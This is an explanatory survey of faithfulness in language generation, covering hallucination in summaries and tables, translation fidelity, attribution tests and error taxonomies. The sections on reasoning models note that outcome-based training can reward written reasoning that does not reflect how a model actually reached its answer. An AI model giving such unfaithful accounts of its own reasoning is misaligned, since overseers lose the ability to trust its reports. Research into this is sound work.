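# Faithfulness in language generation: support from the input, and what it means for LLM reasoning

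## Writing from a source and writing out reasoning

Faithfulness has two meanings in research on machine-written text. In work on summarization, translation and similar tasks, a text is faithful when its source material supports everything in it. An explanation is faithful when it accurately reflects how a system reached its answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now summarize documents and also write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer a question, so both meanings apply to them, and sometimes to the same reply.

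### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, with the opening "So long and thanks for". In their toy version, which has a vocabulary of only four words, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program picks one of these words, say "all", adds it to the end of the text and runs again on the longer text. The probability of "the" is now 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it produces a special marker that ends the response.

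Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token, while the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers is 27 tokens. The loop starts with text called the prompt, which usually contains more than the user typed because developers put standing instructions before the user's question.

Let $x$ be the input, $M$ the model and $y$ the output, a sequence of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The probability that $M$ produces $y$ from $x$ is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens, each one given the input and the tokens before it:

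$$P_M(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_M(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In the toy example, $x$ is "So long and thanks for", and the chance that the next two words are "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines generation as the search for the $y$ that maximizes this product, but chatbots mostly don't work that way. The simplest way to aim for a probable text is to choose the most likely token every time, and according to Jurafsky and Martin the result is generic and often repetitive. The usual method is to adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and then draw the next token at random according to the adjusted probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to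 0.95. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, which makes it harder to test whether changing a prompt changes the answer.

Each of these probabilities depends on the text so far and on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. The parameters encode a lot of information, including grammar, some arithmetic, and the fact that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. The formula doesn't require $M$ to take the content of $y$ from $x$, so a summary can contain a detail that came from the parameters or from an unlucky random draw, and that detail can read as smoothly as the rest.

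### Tasks with a source and tasks without one

Whether such a detail is a fault depends on the task. In their survey, Li and colleagues sort tasks by how much of the output's content is already in the input. A sentence to be translated contains all of it, while an article to be summarized contains more than enough, so the model has to choose what to keep. The input can also be a table or an image that the model describes. They call these tasks "non-open-ended". Stories, essays and poems are open-ended because the input is only a few opening sentences or some keywords and the model has to make up the rest. A single input can then lead to many good outputs that differ in meaning. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), a paper on how models should choose words, makes nearly the same distinction and uses the term "directed" generation for tasks in which the output is a constrained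 transformation of the input.

One of the survey's examples is a small table about a man named Frank Lino. It has a 1938 birth date, a birthplace in Brooklyn and a photo caption that mentions FBI surveillance. The faulty output gets the birth date right but calls Lino an American criminal defense attorney. A reader can catch this error without knowing anything about Lino, because the sentence was supposed to convey what is in the table, and the table doesn't list an occupation.

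If a user asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper, the model has to invent details that aren't in the prompt, such as the keeper's name, a storm and a drowned brother. The prompt limits the story, but the story doesn't report what is in the prompt. This is why only non-open-ended tasks have an obvious source. For open-ended tasks, Li and colleagues instead use agreement with world knowledge, a standard that suits news articles but hardly suits poems. That standard is factual correctness, which is a separate property from faithfulness. A summary that accurately repeats an article's mistake is supported by its source but wrong about the world. The survey concentrates on the non-open-ended tasks.

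The distinction between open-ended generation and writing from a source is not sharp. The survey classes dialogue as open-ended, but one of its examples of unfaithful output comes from a chatbot that says it has no pets when asked, even though its assigned persona has two cats. The persona is a source for that claim and for little else in the conversation.

Only some question answering is writing from a source. "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" doesn't contain the answer, so $M$ has to supply Darwin's name from its parameters. But a user can paste in a passage and tell $M$ to answer from the passage alone. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a prompt like this, and requires the answer to be a short span copied exactly from the passage. The passage is then plainly a source, but it is only part of $x$, which also includes instructions that nobody expects the answer to convey.

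### Reasoning before the answer

Models do better on many problems if they write out intermediate steps first. These steps are the chain of thought, $c$, and the final answer that follows them is $y$. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows the two classic ways to get a model to produce a chain of thought. In its example, the model has to work out how many blue golf balls a juggler has if half of the juggler's 16 balls are golf balls and half of the golf balls are blue.

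One way to get a model to write out its reasoning is to put a worked example in the prompt, such as "Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so he has 5 + 6 = 11." Asked how many of 16 balls are blue golf balls, if half are golf balls and half of those are blue, the model imitates the format. It writes that 16 / 2 = 8 are golf balls and 8 / 2 = 4 of those are blue, so the answer is 4. The other way is to add "Let's think step by step" after the question, with no example. If the examples in the prompt give only answers, the model also gives only an answer, which in this case is again 4.

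Nothing new happens inside the loop. The chain is just the earlier part of the output, and once it is there it belongs to the text from which $M$ continues:

$$P_M(c, y \mid x) = P_M(c \mid x) \cdot P_M(y \mid x, c)$$

Writing out reasoning should help, because the network does a limited amount of computation for each token and later tokens can build on written intermediate results. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a paper about the American law school entrance test, cites theoretical work showing that a chain of thought lets networks of fixed depth solve problems they otherwise couldn't. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes a less encouraging study from before the chatbot era, in which training models to produce explanations along with their answers slightly lowered accuracy, whether the explanation or the answer came first. With ChatGPT and later models,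 a chain of thought often raises accuracy, especially on mathematics. This is some evidence that these models use what they write, at least on problems they can't solve without intermediate steps.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought by default, without being asked. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the large gains from such models to the end of 2024 and after. The main training method is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training raises the probability of the outputs that did well. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, rewards for the outcome alone were enough to bring out backtracking, self-questioning and the exploration of alternative solutions. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026)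 points out that the chains can run to thousands of tokens before the model receives any reward.

A reward of this kind depends only on $y$. Training therefore favours whatever $c$ tends to precede a correct answer, whether or not $c$ is a true account of how $M$ got there. Some developers have used reward models that score each step separately, but those scores measure whether the step is correct, not whether it reflects how $M$ reached its answer.

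Users of commercial systems may not see $c$ at all. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who build on the Claude models, several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, reject requests to turn reasoning off. No setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but many models return no reasoning text by default. The source for that summary is $c$. Someone who reads it to find out how Claude reached an answer is therefore relying on both kinds of faithfulness, because the summary has to match the chain and the chain has to match what the model did.

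### Explaining after the answer

A model can also answer first and explain afterwards. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. This is a self-explanation, a model's own account of why it gives an answer. The term also covers accounts given before the answer, so a chain of thought counts as one when someone reads it as an explanation. However, researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to improve performance rather than to explain answers, as Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

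If $e$ is an explanation that comes after the answer, the order of the factors changes:

$$P_M(y, e \mid x) = P_M(y \mid x) \cdot P_M(e \mid x, y)$$

Changing one line of a prompt can switch a model between reasoning before it answers and explaining its answer afterward. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses one prompt that asks for reasoning followed by the letter of the correct option, and another that asks for the letter followed by an explanation in numbered steps. The two outputs may look much the same.

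The explanation $e$ can't have influenced the answer $y$, because the tokens of $y$ are fixed by the time $M$ writes $e$. The chain $c$ can have influenced $y$, because it is part of the text from which $M$ produces $y$. But $P_M(y \mid x, c)$ may be the same for almost any $c$, if the network gets the answer directly from the question and the written steps don't affect it. And an explanation that played no part in a decision may still describe it correctly, just as people can sometimes explain a decision accurately the next day. So whether an explanation comes before or after the answer doesn't determine whether it is faithful.

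Chen and colleagues expected reasoning written before the answer to be more likely to reveal the model's decision process than an explanation written afterward. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by measuring how well each kind of explanation helped people predict the model's answers to related questions. The chain of thought did not do substantially better. This shows that the expectation can be wrong, but it is weak evidence about current systems, because both models are old and neither was trained as a reasoning model.

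### One word for two relations

Wang and colleagues compare the two definitions of faithfulness and observe that many researchers confuse them. The two are easy to confuse. For example, the question-answering prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* calls for a "self-explanation" of the model's answer that uses only information from the passage and shows why the answer follows from it. A model can meet these requirements, with every sentence of its explanation supported by the passage, and still have picked the answer because it appeared in the first line.

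The opposite assumption is also common. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* treats the written reasoning as showing whether a model reached its answer by reasoning. That is right only if the written reasoning is an accurate record of how the model got there, and a correct answer doesn't show that it is.

We could check the sentence about Frank Lino against a table. For the juggler's golf balls, we have the question, a few lines of division and the answer 4, but nobody can simply read the very large amount of arithmetic inside $M$. "Faithful" can describe how an output relates to its input or how an explanation relates to the process behind an answer. Does the definition of the first relation tell us anything about the second?

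## Faithfulness as support from the source

The usual definition of faithfulness to a source is really a definition of unfaithfulness. For Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a summary contains a hallucination if it has a span of words that the input document does not support. Li and colleagues use the same definition for translation, table description and other tasks with a source. In symbols, with the input $x$ and the output $y$ as before:

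$$y \text{ is unfaithful to } x \iff x \text{ does not support } y_i, \dots, y_j \text{ for some } i \le j$$

An output is faithful if it contains no such span. Because $i$ can equal $j$, a single wrong word makes an output unfaithful, so a page-long summary with one invented date is unfaithful, as is a wholly invented one. A faithful output can paraphrase the source or state anything a reader can infer from it. For example, if a table gives Frank Lino's birth date as October 30, 1938, a sentence saying he turned 30 in 1968 is faithful to the table.

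A word like "2016" doesn't assert anything by itself, so the span has to be read as part of its sentence. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) account for this in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. Their version, for names, dates and numbers, depends on whether a reader could infer the item "in its generated context". The definition also leaves open what counts as "support". A common test is whether a reader of the source would accept the statement with "according to this source" in front of it.

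### From translation to summaries and tables

Evaluators of machine translation needed a similar notion decades earlier. In ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), a study for a US advisory committee, John Carroll separated the intelligibility of a translation from its fidelity to the sense of the original. He had 36 people rate sentences from six English translations of a Russian book, three by humans and three by machines. To measure fidelity, raters read a translated sentence and then the original, or a careful translation of it if they knew no Russian. They scored how much the original added to what they had understood, from 1 if it added nothing to 9 if it completely changed or reversed the meaning. They gave a 0 if the translator had put in extra meaning to help the reader. Omitting a clause therefore lowered a translation's fidelity, but adding something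 helpful did not.

Van Slype (1979), in *Critical Study of Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Machine Translation*, a report for the European Commission, defined fidelity more strictly, as the degree to which the information in the original sentence "reappears without distortion in the translation". Untranslated words and words the system had added both counted against it.

In Carroll's data, intelligibility and fidelity almost always went together, though he thought of them as independent. An unfaithful translation was usually hard to read, so readers had some warning. With neural systems, readers have lost most of that warning. When Maynez and colleagues had people mark incoherent summaries, the marks had almost no correlation with faithfulness (0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

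Unfaithful summaries became a pressing problem once systems wrote their own sentences instead of selecting them from the article. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful to the Original*, used the term "summary faithfulness" for agreement with the facts expressed in the source, and found fake facts in nearly 30% of the outputs of a leading system. In one source sentence, the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims was postponed after the UN refugee agency pulled out of a scheme to return refugees to their homes. In the system's summary, the Muslims were postponed and the agency pulled out of Bosnia. Almost every word came from the source, and the summary scored well on word overlap with the human headline. Cao and colleagues extracted short statements of who did what from the source and gave them to the system as a second input, which cut the number of fake summaries by 80%.

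A text is easier to check against its source when the source is a table. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, had systems write reports of basketball games from tables of statistics, with 628 entries per game on average. One neural report mistakenly said that the Rockets out-rebounded the Rockets. To measure accuracy, a program extracted facts from each report, such as a player's name and points total, and looked them up in the table. For one neural system, only 47% of the extracted facts matched the table. The best neural system reached 71%, and a fill-in-the-blanks template reached 99%.

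### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Maynez and colleagues illustrate two kinds of hallucination with a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative primary for mayor of London. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but it doesn't support the claim that Khan had held the office. This is an intrinsic hallucination, which misrepresents material from the source.

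Another system called the winner "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The article doesn't mention a Nigel, so the name is an extrinsic hallucination, an addition to the source. A third system gave the year of the election as 2016, which is correct but also an extrinsic hallucination, because the article doesn't contain it. A fourth system avoided hallucination by writing only that Goldsmith would contest the London mayoral election.

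Researchers define the two kinds of hallucination slightly differently. Maynez and colleagues mostly classify them by where the material came from. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. By that definition, the Khan error looks extrinsic, because the article leaves open whether he had ever been mayor.

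Wrong dates cause the opposite problem. Ji and colleagues class a summary that dates the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 as intrinsic, because the source gives 2019. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) classes a nearly identical error as extrinsic. A system changed the year of Ban Ki-moon's re-election as UN Secretary-General from 2011 to 2007, and 2007 is nowhere in the source. All of these outputs are unfaithful under all of the definitions, but percentages of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" errors from different papers may not be comparable.

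### Finer types of error

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sort errors by which part of the statement is wrong. In their example text, the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014. To produce the vaccine, scientists sequenced the DNA of Ebola, then identified possible vaccines, and finally ran successful trials. The text adds that scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year. The table adapts their examples.

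| Type of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| Entity | Who or what took part | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Co-reference | What a pronoun refers to | The FDA approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. They think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year. |
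| Discourse link | The order of events, or cause and effect | Scientists run successful trials and then sequence the DNA. |

Li and colleagues treat these five as kinds of intrinsic error. Pagnoni and colleagues have two more categories, one for information from outside the article and one for sentences too ungrammatical to check.

The discourse-link example shows why a span can be hard to judge in isolation. Both steps are in the source, and the only error is the order implied by "then". Pagnoni and colleagues therefore had annotators judge each sentence within its whole summary. The annotators agreed moderately well on whether a sentence contained an error (0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on the type of error (0.39). *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) still uses these error categories to test how well language models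 judge the faithfulness of summaries.

### Supported and true

Pagnoni and colleagues call all of these "factual errors", even though they are judged against the article rather than the world. Ji and colleagues trace much of the confusion in the field to this habit. If "fact" means whatever is in the source, factuality and faithfulness are the same thing. If it means a fact about the world, a summary can be faithful but false because it repeats an error in the source, or true but unfaithful because it adds something the source doesn't support.

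Suppose a newspaper misprints the year of the Ebola vaccine's approval as 2009. A summary that repeats this date is faithful to the article, even though the date is wrong. If the summary silently corrects the year to 2019, it is unfaithful, because nothing in the article supports that date. Faithfulness can therefore be checked against the article alone, without the outside evidence needed to check truth.

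True but unsupported statements don't have to be corrections. In an example from Cao, Dong and Cheung, an article about asylum seekers refers to "Mr Juncker", and BART, a summarization model, expands this to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are right, but neither is in the article. Maynez and colleagues describe a case where even an intrinsic hallucination is true. An article might discuss Barack Obama and the office of the US president without connecting them, and a journalist who knows that he was president writes "President Obama".

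### How often summaries went beyond their source

A study by Maynez and colleagues made this a central problem in summarization. They randomly selected 500 articles from the test set of XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and had four systems summarize each one. PTGen could copy words directly from the article, and TConvS2S used a convolutional network. TranS2S and BertS2S both used the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, but only BertS2S started from a network trained on large amounts of general text.

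Including the journalists' own summaries, there were 2,500 article-summary pairs. Three trained annotators read each pair, marked the unsupported spans and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the hallucinated system summaries were true. The figures are percentages of 500 summaries.

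| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Extrinsic, but summary true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.2 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 3.4 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 6.6 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not checked |

By the span definition, the journalists' summaries were about as unfaithful as the machines', mostly because of how XSum was built. Each "summary" is the introductory sentence a journalist wrote for an article, and the "document" is the rest of the article. The introduction often contains details that the rest doesn't repeat. A system trained on such pairs learns to add details too, but it doesn't have the journalist's knowledge of the story.

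Other data support this explanation. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 92% of system summaries of XSum articles, but in only 43% of summaries of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For BART, Li and colleagues give figures of 66.7% on XSum and 24.7% on the CNN and Daily Mail collection. So the well-known finding that most machine summaries were unfaithful is partly due to XSum. It is also dated, since all of these systems are far weaker than current language models.

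The paper's other well-known finding, that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, comes from the last column of the table. The figure is about 94% pooled over the four systems and just under 90% for BertS2S alone. These figures somewhat overstate the error rate, because a summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed, and each judgment covered the whole sentence. A correct "2016" in a summary that also got the MP's name wrong would count as an error.

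Cao, Dong and Cheung judged names, dates and numbers one at a time and found a much lower error rate. In 800 BART summaries of XSum articles, they found 441 extrinsic additions that were true and 421 (49%) that were false or that they couldn't confirm. Some of the gap must come from the better model and some from the different unit of counting. We can't separate these effects from the two studies alone, so neither 94% nor 49% is the error rate of unsupported content in general.

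Maynez and colleagues also measured how well automatic scores agree with the human judgements of faithfulness. The standard score at the time, ROUGE, counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one. Its correlation with the judgements was 0.197 at best. A program trained to recognize when one text entails another, meaning that anyone who accepts the first should accept the second, reached 0.431. ROUGE's poor result isn't surprising, because it measures resemblance to a journalist's sentence that usually has unsupported content itself. A wrong first name also reduces the number of matching words by only one.

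Entailment was a better but still rough measure of faithfulness. When Maynez and colleagues used it to choose the best of the four systems' summaries for each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S alone.

### Are true additions a fault?

Researchers disagree about whether a summarizer should avoid additions such as "European Commission President" when the article has only "Mr Juncker", though nobody in this literature disputes that the addition goes beyond the article. Pagnoni and colleagues take the strict view that summaries "should only contain information that can be deduced from the original text". Maynez and colleagues are more lenient. They argue that people draw on background knowledge when they summarize, and that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. They accept hallucinations that make a summary better, provided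 that the summary is true given the document and the relevant background knowledge.

Few of the additions in their own study were true, which made this position harder to defend. Cao, Dong and Cheung tried to make the lenient view workable by separating true additions from false ones. They compared how probable a name is in its sentence when a model is given the article and when it isn't. If the article hardly raises the probability, the name is more likely to be wrong. A classifier built on these probabilities correctly labeled 91% of names, dates and numbers as true or false, compared with 81% for checking whether the item appears in the article. They then trained a summarizer with a penalty for false items only, so that it could keep the true additions.

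Requiring support from the source can also introduce errors, as happened when Chen and colleagues tried to repair summaries. Their program looked for names and numbers that weren't in the article and tried replacing them with items of the same type that were. In a sample of 95 changed summaries, extrinsic hallucinations fell from 71.7% to 9.2% and the share of faithful summaries rose from 23.8% to 59.5%, but intrinsic hallucinations rose from 1.7% to 29.1%. One summary had correctly given Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, but the article didn't include that number, so the program changed it to 39, a number that appeared there.

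The case for strictness is strongest when the reader wants to know what the document contains. If a lawyer asks for a summary of a witness statement, a true detail that the witness never gave is a serious error. But someone catching up on the news may be glad to learn who Mr Juncker is. Ji and colleagues find little tolerance for additions in summaries and table descriptions, and more in open-ended conversation, where a system should also be engaging. They also point out that unverifiable content is a risk even when some of it is true, because a reader with only the source can't tell which part is. It seems best to use "unsupported" as a description and to judge by the task whether an unsupported statement is a fault.

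### Faithful does not mean complete

The span definition applies to every part of the output but doesn't specify how much of the input the output must convey. A system that copies only the first sentence of an article is therefore perfectly faithful, as long as the sentence keeps its meaning out of context. Maynez and colleagues warn that this makes entailment scores easy to game, and recommend combining them with a comparison to a human-written summary.

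Wiseman and colleagues measured the two properties separately. Their template system always listed the six top scorers in the same format. A program that checked its facts against the table of statistics found 99% of them supported, but only 18% were ones the human writer had chosen to include. The system also ended every report with the same sentence about the teams' next opponents, which the table couldn't support. The program checked facts such as points totals, not claims like that one, so the 99% doesn't guarantee faithfulness in the full sense.

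This differs from the older notion of fidelity in Carroll and Van Slype, where lost information made a translation less faithful. That makes sense for translation, which is supposed to convey everything. But a summary has to leave most things out, so if every omission counted as unfaithful, no summary would be faithful.

Some omissions do make an output unfaithful because they change the meaning of the remaining words, as dropping "unlikely" from the sentence about the COVID-19 vaccine would. Others leave every span supported but still mislead. According to the BBC article, Goldsmith won 70% of the vote, but only 9,227 people took part, and some Conservatives wanted an inquiry into the process. A summary that gave only the 70% would be faithful by the span definition, but it would make his victory look better than it was. It is harder to say whether an explanation of a model's answer can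 be selective in the same way and still count as faithful, because the reader usually has no article to check it against.

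## What counts as supported, and how it is measured

The span definition of faithfulness needs a clear definition of "support." In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues formalized the "according to this source" test as Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). They wrote it for summaries, descriptions of tables, and chatbots that answer questions from a retrieved document.

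### The "according to" test

The definition starts with the simplest case, a standalone proposition, which is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret without any context except the time of speaking. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is one. "He was 25 years old" isn't, because a reader can't tell who "he" is, and neither is "George Harrison was 25 years old", because it doesn't say when. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is a standalone proposition, because a reader only needs to know when it was said to interpret it.

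A source $P$ supports a standalone proposition $s$ if a "generic hearer" would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, with the sentence "According to $P$, $s$". The generic hearer is an idealized ordinary reader with no private information about the speaker. The evaluator chooses how confident this reader has to be, and can require more confidence for medical summaries than for sports reports.

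Most sentences in a conversation depend on context for their meaning. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for George Harrison's first solo album and learns that it was "Wonderwall Music", from November 1968. The user then asks how old Harrison was at the time, and the chatbot replies "he was 25 years old". To judge this reply, an evaluator first replaces it with its explicature, a linguistics term for a paraphrase that makes a sentence's meaning in context explicit. Here the explicature is that George Harrison was 25 years old when his first solo album, "Wonderwall Music", came out in November 1968. The fragment "25 years old" would have the same explicature. The reply "the band was The Beatles" would have none, because nobody had mentioned a band and the meaning is unclear. Rashkin and colleagues call such a sentence uninterpretable.

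In full, a sentence $s$ in a context $c$ is attributable to identified sources if it meets four conditions:

1. The system supplies a source $P$ along with $s$.
2. $s$ is interpretable in $c$, so it has an explicature $E(c, s)$.
3. $E(c, s)$ is a standalone proposition.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to $P$, $E(c, s)$".

The third condition excludes questions. "Have you heard that album?" has a clear explicature but doesn't state anything that a source could support. Explicatures also let the evaluator judge a span like "2016", which asserts nothing by itself, as a complete statement with its context filled in.

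### Arithmetic and background knowledge

The source for the reply about Harrison's age is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the month of his debut solo album, November 1968, but not his age. The reader subtracts 1943 from 1968 to get 25 and checks that Harrison's birthday comes before November. The reader also has to work out that "his album" means Harrison's, which requires knowing that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums. Hardly anyone would object to these inferences.

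The support is less clear in Rashkin and colleagues' second example. The source gives running times of 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. The candidate sentence says the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, and the addition is no harder than the subtraction in Harrison's case. But the source doesn't say that these three films make up the trilogy, so the reader has to know that already. The reader also has to assume that all three figures are for theatrical editions, though the source specifies this only for the first. A reader who knows the films will probably accept the sentence, but there is no basis for accepting it without having heard of them.

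The formal definition leaves such cases to the judgment of a generic hearer, who doesn't exist. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators differ in cultural background and expertise. They told theirs to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text, but the Harrison example shows that nobody can read a text without making some assumptions.

### How annotators applied the test

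Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, judged outputs from four datasets. Five of them judged each output, and the majority decided the result. They first saw only the output, with any preceding conversation, and answered whether they could interpret all of it. If they could, they then saw the source and judged whether it fully supported all the information in the output. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at first because people who can see it tend to use it to fill gaps in an unclear sentence.

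The standard was strict about detail. In one training example, the source dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904. The answer "late 1904" fails because the source doesn't specify the time of year. Answers did not have to be relevant, however. When a user asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, the system listed the bands that led it. The annotators marked this answer as attributable because the source supported it, even though it didn't answer the question.

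The table gives results for selected systems, each from about 200 examples. T5 and BigBird are older language models, and MatchSum builds summaries by copying sentences from the article. The last column is a percentage of the interpretable outputs only.

| Task | Output by | Interpretable (%) | Attributable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a web passage | T5, given the passage | 99.0 | 87.9 |
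| | T5, not given the passage | 57.8 | 25.2 |
| | People (reference answers) | 99.0 | 87.8 |
| Conversation about Wikipedia facts | T5 | 98.4 | 39.8 |
| | T5, trained to stay close to the source | 99.5 | 92.4 |
| | People | 100.0 | 15.6 |
| News summaries | MatchSum | 90.0 | 99.4 |
| | BigBird | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| | People | 86.0 | 54.1 |

Rashkin and colleagues tested the T5 model without giving it the passage, as a check on the method. The model's score fell as they expected, but a quarter of its interpretable answers were still attributable to the passage. Support is a relation between two texts, and it can hold even if neither influenced the other.

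People score low for much the same reason that the journalists did poorly on XSum. The crowd workers who wrote the Wikipedia conversations were free to add their own opinions and experiences. Many of the news summaries came from article highlights, which may refer to a headline or a picture that the dataset leaves out.

Annotators agreed with each other fairly well about support, with scores from 0.69 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the paper's authors discussed 50 examples from each of two tasks until they reached a consensus, and the annotators agreed less with that consensus (0.61 and 0.54). The authors were usually stricter. Many disputes were about names. One passage referred to an award winner only as "she" and "veneman", and three of five annotators did not accept it as support for a sentence about Ann Veneman.

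The guidelines also classify an output as "not fully attributable" if it misrepresents the source by omitting important context. The summary that reported Zac Goldsmith's 70% of the vote but not the tiny turnout meets the span definition, but an annotator could fail it under this rule. The instructions use a standard from journalism, which is whether the source's writer would agree that the output represents it accurately.

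Other evaluators are more lenient. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model that judges faithfulness. Under that prompt, an incomplete answer passes as long as the context supports what the answer does say. The two rules conflict only when an omission misleads, which is when readers most need a rule.

### Sources that are false or contradict themselves

False sources are easy to handle because support doesn't depend on truth. Under the AIS guidelines, annotators should disregard whether the source is correct or trustworthy.

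Quotations are harder, because an article can report a claim without endorsing it. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, had two graduate students label 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries. Under their rules, a summary may state the content of a quotation as fact if the article names who said it, but claims from anonymous sources must keep their uncertainty. One of their documents is about a Russian jet that Turkey shot down. Turkey insists that the jet ignored warnings to leave its airspace, and Russia maintains that the jet was inside Syria. Taken literally, the rule lets a summary state either version as fact. A reader who puts "according to the article" in front of either version would object, since the article only reports that each government said so.

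Ding and colleagues define support as logical implication. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every sentence, so an article that gives the number of deaths as 12 in one paragraph and 14 in another would support any death toll and any unrelated claim. To avoid this problem, they remove documents that contradict themselves and assume that the rest don't contradict what is known about the world.

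The "according to" test works better when the source contradicts itself, because ordinary readers don't draw arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction. They would accept "the article gives two different death tolls", but might well disagree about "12 people died", which the article both states and denies.

### Inferences that readers dispute

Ding and colleagues mainly wanted to replace the generic hearer with explicit categories. They write $D$ for the document, $E$ for knowledge about the world, $s$ for a summary sentence and $\vDash$ for "logically implies". $E$ excludes knowledge of the language, since nobody can read $D$ without it.

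| Category | Definition | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | $D \vDash s$, and everything in $s$ has an equivalent in $D$ | A jet's "black box" was opened on Friday, as in the article. | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | $D \vDash s$, but $s$ isn't just a paraphrase | Eugene's athletics championships weren't the first awarded without bidding. The article mentions an earlier case. | 13% |
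| Out-Dependent | $D \nvDash s$, but $D$ and $E$ together imply $s$ | Jack Nicklaus won the Masters six times. The article mentions six green jackets. | 9% |
| Fabricated | $D$ implies neither $s$ nor its negation, and adding $E$ doesn't help | A golfer tied a record with two holes-in-one. The record was for five by all players in a day. | 12% |
| Contradicting | $D \vDash \neg s$ | A fight is McGregor's eighth title defence. It is his opponent's. | about 3% |
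| Ambiguous | The category depends on how one reads the text | A plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The date may belong to the protests or to the move. | under 1% |

The remaining sentences make no factual claim. By these definitions, the document implicitly supports Harrison's age, because a reader can work it out from the text with arithmetic and ordinary reading. The trilogy's running time is Out-Dependent, because the reader needs to know which films belong to the trilogy.

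The green jacket example shows why annotators disagree. The winner of the Masters golf tournament receives a green jacket, so a golf fan reads "collected his sixth" to mean that Nicklaus won for the sixth time. A reader who doesn't know this thinks the article is only about clothing. Both readers apply the "according to" test correctly but get different answers.

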